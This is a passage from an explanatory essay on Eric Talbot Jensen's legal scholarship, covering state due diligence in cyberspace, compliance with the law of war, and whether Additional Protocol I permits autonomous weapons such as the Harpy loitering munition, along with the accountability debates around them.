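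Jensen has written three pieces on this duty with Sean Watts, his co-author on a range of subjects since 2007. In the title of their 2017 article, they ask whether the duty would be a "gentle civilizer or crude destabilizer". The answer depends on how the duty interacts with countermeasures. A countermeasure is a normally unlawful act that a state may take to make another state stop breaking the law. It must be proportionate, and most lawyers think it may not involve force.

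Suppose criminals use servers in country B to lock the patient records of hospitals in country A. Country A usually cannot prove that B's government is behind the attack, so it has no grounds for countermeasures. If B has a duty of due diligence, A only needs to show that B knew about the servers and failed to act. The threat of countermeasures may make B shut them down, and the hospitals recover without further conflict. But B may be poor and slow, or may doubt A's evidence. A could then declare B in breach, break into B's networks and disable the servers itself, perhaps along with others belonging to innocent businesses. B would see this as an intrusion and might retaliate.

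A government that wanted access to B's networks anyway could use a weak complaint as an excuse. A state must normally ask the other to comply before it takes countermeasures, which offers some protection, but the law allows an exception for urgent cases, and cyber attacks are often urgent. Strong cyber powers would benefit most, because few other states have the skill to take such measures.

The question matters for American strategy, which Jensen and Watts discussed in a 2021 chapter. US Cyber Command aims to "defend forward", or disrupt hostile activity at its source, which often involves computers in third countries. A binding duty could give the United States a legal basis for acting there, but it would also expose the country to complaints about the many servers on its soil that foreign hackers use. In 2021 the US government said it had not found enough state practice to show that the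 duty exists as a general legal rule. France and Germany, among others, say it does.

### Law as "friction"

Jensen returned to the value of obeying the law in *Law as "Friction"*, an article published by Just Security on 1 December 2026. Schmitt and Jensen (2026) argue that people who treat compliance with international law merely as a constraint systematically misjudge its effects in war. Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian military theorist, used "friction" for everything that makes war harder in practice than on paper, such as bad weather, tired soldiers and false reports. A commander who thinks of law in this way will see a lawyer's objection to an air strike as only a delay.

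That attitude has had powerful supporters, including Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary. In February 2025 he dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force and said he did not want people who would be roadblocks to the president's orders.

There are good reasons to expect armed forces to benefit from obeying the law. Enemy soldiers surrender more readily if they expect decent treatment, and allies are more willing to share bases and intelligence. Villagers who have not lost relatives to an air strike may be more willing to report a roadside bomb. In *The Changing Rules of War* (2017), a collection from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Joseph Felter and Jacob Shapiro present limiting civilian casualties as part of a winning strategy. Corn and Jensen similarly wrote in 2009 that restraint in attacks on non-state fighters makes an operation look more legitimate.

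But in 2005 Jensen himself wrote that weaker opponents strike at known weaknesses, and he counted an army's compliance with the law of war among them. A militia that keeps its rockets in a school, for example, gains from its enemy's restraint. This is consistent with the 2026 thesis, which denies only that compliance is *merely* a constraint. A commander still has to know whether compliance helps more than it hurts in a particular war, which is hard to measure. Rich, well-trained armies tend both to obey the law more and to win more, so their victories are weak evidence of the effect of compliance itself.

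Some governments have also won while treating civilians brutally. Sri Lanka defeated the Tamil Tigers in 2009, and a UN panel later found credible allegations that government shelling had killed large numbers of civilians. If officers learn to obey the law because it helps them win, they may want an exemption when it doesn't. The law of armed conflict gives them none, because its drafters already took military needs into account.

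## What does he argue about autonomous weapons and future warfare?

In 2013 and 2014 Jensen published two articles on how technology would change war and how lawyers should respond. Soldiers say that armies prepare for the last war, and he thought lawyers were even further behind. States adopted the Fourth Geneva Convention, which protects civilians, only after the mass killing of civilians in the Second World War. In *The Future of the Law of Armed Conflict*, Jensen (2014) argued that lawyers could prepare in advance, because some of the technologies that will strain the law are already visible.

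Jensen borrowed a hypothetical scenario from The Atlantic. An anonymous person online holds a competition to deliver a virus, and a Harvard student catches it and spreads it around campus. Thousands of people get a flu-like illness, but the virus kills only the president of the United States, who is about to speak there and whose DNA activates a second, lethal function. Lawyers would have to decide whether this was an armed attack, and whether the answer changes if the sender was a private individual. They would also have to decide whether a weapon that infects thousands of civilians to kill one person counts as discriminate.

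Jensen grouped changes in warfare by where people fight, who fights and what means they use. He described two possible responses. An "ostrich" says that the current rules are enough, and that new weapons must comply with them or stay unused. The second response is modeled on the *Heliconius* butterfly, which adapted to the poisons of the passion vine it feeds on and now uses them against its predators. Jensen wanted the law to adapt this way before new weapons did their greatest harm, though he expected the existing rules to cover most future conflicts.

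Autonomous weapons soon became his main example. According to his CV, Jensen testified in April 2015 at an experts' meeting of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty forum in which states discuss autonomous weapons. Alcala and Jensen's *The Impact of Emerging Technologies on the Law of Armed Conflict* (2019), the book from his Lieber workshop, includes a chapter by Jensen and Alan Hickey on using new technology to improve compliance with the law.

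### The argument from disagreement

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without human intervention. In a 2018 post for a Red Cross blog, *The human nature of international humanitarian law*, Jensen asked whether the law demands the best protection possible for victims of war or only the best protection humanly possible. A machine connected to many sensors might pick out the fighters in a crowd more reliably than a soldier who is tired, frightened or angry. If only the result matters, states should develop such machines. If the law requires a human decision, they may build machines to advise soldiers but not to replace them. In either case, he wrote, a state must first test the weapon thoroughly and show that it can apply the law correctly.

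Jensen (2020), in *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error)*, gave his answer in three steps:

1. States in the CCW disagree about whether a human must decide on each target.
2. The law therefore does not currently require a human decision.
3. States should continue their research, because these weapons may comply with the law better than people do and protect civilians in new ways.

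The first step of his argument was right in 2020. Jensen recounts in his second article of that year, on precautions, that Greece and Germany thought the law required some human control, while Britain preferred to speak of safeguards across a weapon's whole life, from design to use. Paul Ney, the Pentagon's General Counsel, said there was "nothing intrinsically valuable about manually operating a weapon system".

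Jensen predicted in 2020 that proposals to ban autonomous weapons were unlikely to succeed, and as of late 2026 they had not. In November, the 128 parties to the CCW met in Geneva and could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). They promised more talks to develop new rules within two years. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (The News International, *'Killer robots'*, 2026). The final text leaves open whether any future measures will be binding (CNA, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, 2026).

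The second step is weaker. It depends on the principle that states may do whatever international law does not forbid, which lawyers trace to the *Lotus* case of 1927. But Article 57 of Additional Protocol I already regulates attacks, and no one can say what it leaves open without interpreting it. States that disagree about what a treaty means are still bound by it. In *Hamdan*, the Supreme Court resolved a similar dispute over Common Article 3 by interpreting the text.

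Disagreement among states matters more for customary law. When so many governments disagree, it is hard to argue either that a separate customary rule requiring a human decision has formed or that states have agreed to let machines decide. Because the CCW works by consensus, a few governments can block a text that most others want, so its failures are poor evidence of what most states believe. The 100 countries' demand for a treaty could even help Jensen's argument, since a government that asks for a new rule may be admitting that the old ones don't contain it. But it may only want to put an existing duty into words that Russia cannot dispute.

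Jensen's case therefore depends on what Article 57 means, which is the subject of the article on precautions.

### Article 57 and the radar hunter

Jensen reads Article 57 as a list of things that someone or something must work out before and during an attack. In his view, nothing in it requires a human to do this. One of his examples of an autonomous weapon is the Harpy NG, an Israeli loitering munition that resembles a drone, can stay in the air for up to nine hours, and attacks enemy radars in an area a human has chosen. Jensen mentions it only in a footnote, but it is a useful test of his reading. Suppose an officer launches one to destroy air-defence radars behind the front.

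Article 57(1) requires "constant care" for civilians in all military operations, not only in attacks. The munition should therefore not hit an airliner on its way to the target, or fall on a village if it loses communications.

The officer must next do everything feasible to verify the target. The officer has already done part of this by deciding that air-defence radars in the area are military objectives, and the munition does the rest by comparing the signals it detects with a stored description to find a particular radar. The officer must also consider whether another weapon or tactic would endanger fewer civilians. Jensen stresses that these duties are the same for every technology, so in his view autonomy adds no further requirement.

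Proportionality is harder to judge, because a munition that senses only radar signals cannot detect how many people are beside the radar. Before launch, the officer has to estimate the harm for any radar the munition might find in the area during the next nine hours. That may be easy in an empty desert, but in a town the enemy could park a mobile radar next to a school after the launch.

If the expected harm becomes excessive, Article 57(2)(b) requires the attacker to cancel or suspend the attack. Jensen accepts that every autonomous system must be able to do this, whether the new information comes from outside or from its own sensors. He also points out that nobody can recall an artillery shell after firing it, and the law has never banned artillery for that reason. But a shell usually lands within a minute or two, so there is much less time for the facts to change than when a munition searches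 for hours.

When several targets offer a similar military advantage, Article 57(3) requires the attacker to choose the one that endangers civilians least. Jensen concedes that this "inherently requires judgment", and that any autonomous weapon would have to make the choice correctly. He thinks such weapons may have an advantage here, because a machine that risks no pilot can circle for longer and collect more information before it strikes.

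The radar example supports Jensen's claim that the law does not forbid every autonomous weapon. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) similarly concludes that the principle of distinction limits when and where armies may use these weapons but cannot justify a blanket ban. The example gives less support to his larger claim that machines may one day do the whole analysis. A radar that guides missiles is military by nature, and a human has already chosen the area and the kind of target and weighed the likely harm, so very little of the analysis is left to the munition.

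Jensen's usual answer to harder cases is the weapons review, in which a state's lawyers and engineers test a new weapon before its forces use it. This works well for distinction, because testers can show a system a thousand vehicles and count its mistakes. It is much less clear how they would test proportionality. Jensen quotes a computer scientist, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who asks how a system can learn the rule from precisely labelled examples when the law is deliberately vague. Careful officers can disagree about proportionality, so testers have no agreed answer to check the system's decisions against, and Jensen leaves the problem to future technology.

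### Who plans or decides?

The duties in Article 57(2)(a) fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". In ordinary English, "those who" means people. The negotiating history that Jensen cites also supports this reading. The Swiss delegation to the conference that drafted the Protocol complained that the phrase might burden junior officers with duties that belonged to their superiors. The delegates were arguing about which people had the duties and assumed that the duties belonged to people.

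Jensen disagrees with critics who say that nobody would be accountable for an autonomous weapon's unlawful attack. He argues that responsibility extends to everyone who plans or decides on an attack, at every level of command. In an example he takes from Merel Ekelhof, an F-16 pilot bombs a target in bad weather without seeing it. The pilot relies on a targeting team that has already checked the target, on the aircraft's computer and on the bomb's guidance system. Control over attacks like this was already spread among many people and machines before autonomous weapons existed.

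This is a good answer to the view that the law requires the person at the trigger to judge the target, but it works only because people elsewhere in the system did judge it. If Jensen relies on human planners to fill the accountability gap, he has to accept that Article 57 is addressed to humans. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* says that the rules on attacks impose obligations on persons, not weapons.

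How much of the work those people may hand to a machine remains an open question. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is legally a military objective, and identifying the particular person or object to attack. When an officer sends a weapon to look for any member of a category, nobody can complete the last task until the weapon has found one. Sari concludes that the duty to verify continues after launch.

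That conclusion helps Jensen's argument because it means that a machine already does part of the verification in weapons such as the Harpy. But it also creates a difficulty, because nobody can weigh the civilian harm from attacking a particular target before knowing which target it is. Unless a human can step in once the weapon has found something, either the machine must assess proportionality itself or the officer must rely on an estimate for the whole area.

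### The Red Cross and its critics

Jensen's main opponent in the article on precautions is the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC objects to the loss of human control over the use of force, which its *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* calls an immediate concern. In its view, the rules on attacks require the people who plan, decide on and carry them out to make judgements that depend on the context. The ICRC does not oppose new military technology as such, and accepts that more precise weapons may help to spare civilians.

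The case for this view is strong. A sensor can detect that an object fits a description, but the law requires a judgment about a particular object at a particular moment, such as whether the soldier in the doorway is trying to surrender. The person who launches an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will hit, or when, and so cannot have made that judgment. A machine that has only matched a pattern hasn't made it either, because it doesn't understand what a life or a military advantage is worth. Better average results would not remove the objection. A defendant could likewise refuse trial by a formula, even one that convicted fewer innocent people than judges do, because someone ought to consider the case.

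A supporter of Jensen could reply that the comparison with a trial is misleading because the residents of a bombed street, unlike a defendant, have no right to a hearing and would probably prefer the weapon least likely to kill them. That is a serious reply if such an autonomous weapon exists. Jensen's evidence in 2018 was that machines had outperformed people at diagnosing illnesses and playing complex games, but neither task involves an enemy trying to deceive the machine.

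In practice the two sides are closer than this suggests. In 2021 the ICRC recommended that states ban autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable or that target people. It wanted limits on the rest, including on their types of target and on how long and how widely they operate. A Harpy that searched an empty desert for half an hour might satisfy both the ICRC and Jensen. They would disagree about a machine that targets soldiers in a city. It would have to recognise surrender, a problem Jensen spoke about in September 2025, and cope with false white flags like those American troops met in Fallujah. During the Geneva conference, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to act now to preserve "meaningful human control".

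In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the law professor Kevin Jon Heller (2023) challenges the assumption that humans are special, which he finds in nearly every critique of autonomous weapons. Some critics say a combatant who decides to kill must suffer psychologically and risk sacrifice. Others say machines can never comply with the law because they lack human understanding and compassion.

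Real soldiers often fall short of both ideals. Artillery crews may face little danger from the people they shell. In 2015 the crew of an American gunship mistook a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a building that the Taliban had seized, and killed at least forty-two people.

Marta Bo, a specialist in international criminal law, answered Heller in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025). She rejects framing the debate as humans against autonomous weapons systems (AWS), and she rejects comparing machine error with human error. Heller defended his position in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025).

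The hospital in Kunduz was on the military's no-strike list, and software that checked the list and warned the crew might have prevented the attack without choosing any targets. If the law demands the best protection possible, as Jensen argues, an autonomous weapon should therefore be compared with a soldier who has good software, not with a soldier alone. A software fault can also do wider harm than one crew's mistake, because it can recur in every weapon that runs the program.

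### Mistakes and war crimes

Jensen returned to accountability with Makayla Beitler in *Battlefield Artificial Intelligence and War Crimes Prosecutions* (2024), which grew out of his 2023 talk at Texas Tech. In 2020 he had claimed that there was no accountability gap if the duty of "those who plan or decide" to take precautions was read broadly. But breaching that duty is not necessarily a crime. The war crime of attacking civilians generally requires intent, and if an autonomous weapon mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle, the officer who launched it intended to destroy an armoured vehicle, not to attack civilians. Commanders can be guilty of failing to prevent their subordinates' crimes, but that rule does not cover the weapon's mistake because a machine cannot commit a crime. Prosecutors would have a better chance if the officer knew that the weapon was unreliable, because some courts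 have accepted recklessness in place of intent.

Human mistakes leave much the same gap. The US military disciplined sixteen people over the Kunduz attack, but none faced criminal charges. In 2020 Jensen endorsed Laura Dickinson's proposal, from the volume he edited with Alcala, to rely more on administrative measures such as inquiries, sanctions and reforms. These don't require proof of intent, and an inquiry can lead an army to correct a faulty program as well as punish an officer. But they depend on the army's willingness to investigate itself.

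Jensen also extends responsibility to the people who develop and approve a weapon. This is hard to square with the text, because an engineer who wrote part of a program years earlier did not plan or decide on a particular attack. When dozens of people share responsibility for a weapon, each can plausibly blame someone else for the mistake.

### Recalibrating the rules

Jensen's latest article, *Emerging Technologies and Targeting During Armed Conflict*, returns to the scheme of places, actors and means. Hofstetter and Jensen (2026) argue that older limits on war are weakening because geography matters less in cyberspace and outer space, more actors are not states, and some weapons do no physical damage. They think the core principles of LOAC remain sound and do not need wholesale reform, but that states should recalibrate how they apply them, including what counts as an "attack" and how to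 judge proportionality.

This is more cautious than the 2014 article, and it makes a tension in his work easier to see. In 2014 Jensen compared lawyers who said that the current rules were sufficient and that new technologies must fit them to ostriches. In 2020 he took a very similar position to theirs on autonomous weapons, arguing that Article 57 applies to them as it stands, that a weapon that cannot comply is unlawful, and that the law requires nothing more. He can reply that he opposes only one new rule, a requirement of human judgement, because he thinks it would lead to more deaths.

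That reply is not an argument against narrower rules. States could limit how long a munition may search, or require a new human decision when it moves from open country into a town. Both rules would leave the principles of LOAC unchanged and still allow weapons like the Harpy. States that adopted them in the next two years of CCW talks would also be acting early, as Jensen urged in 2014.
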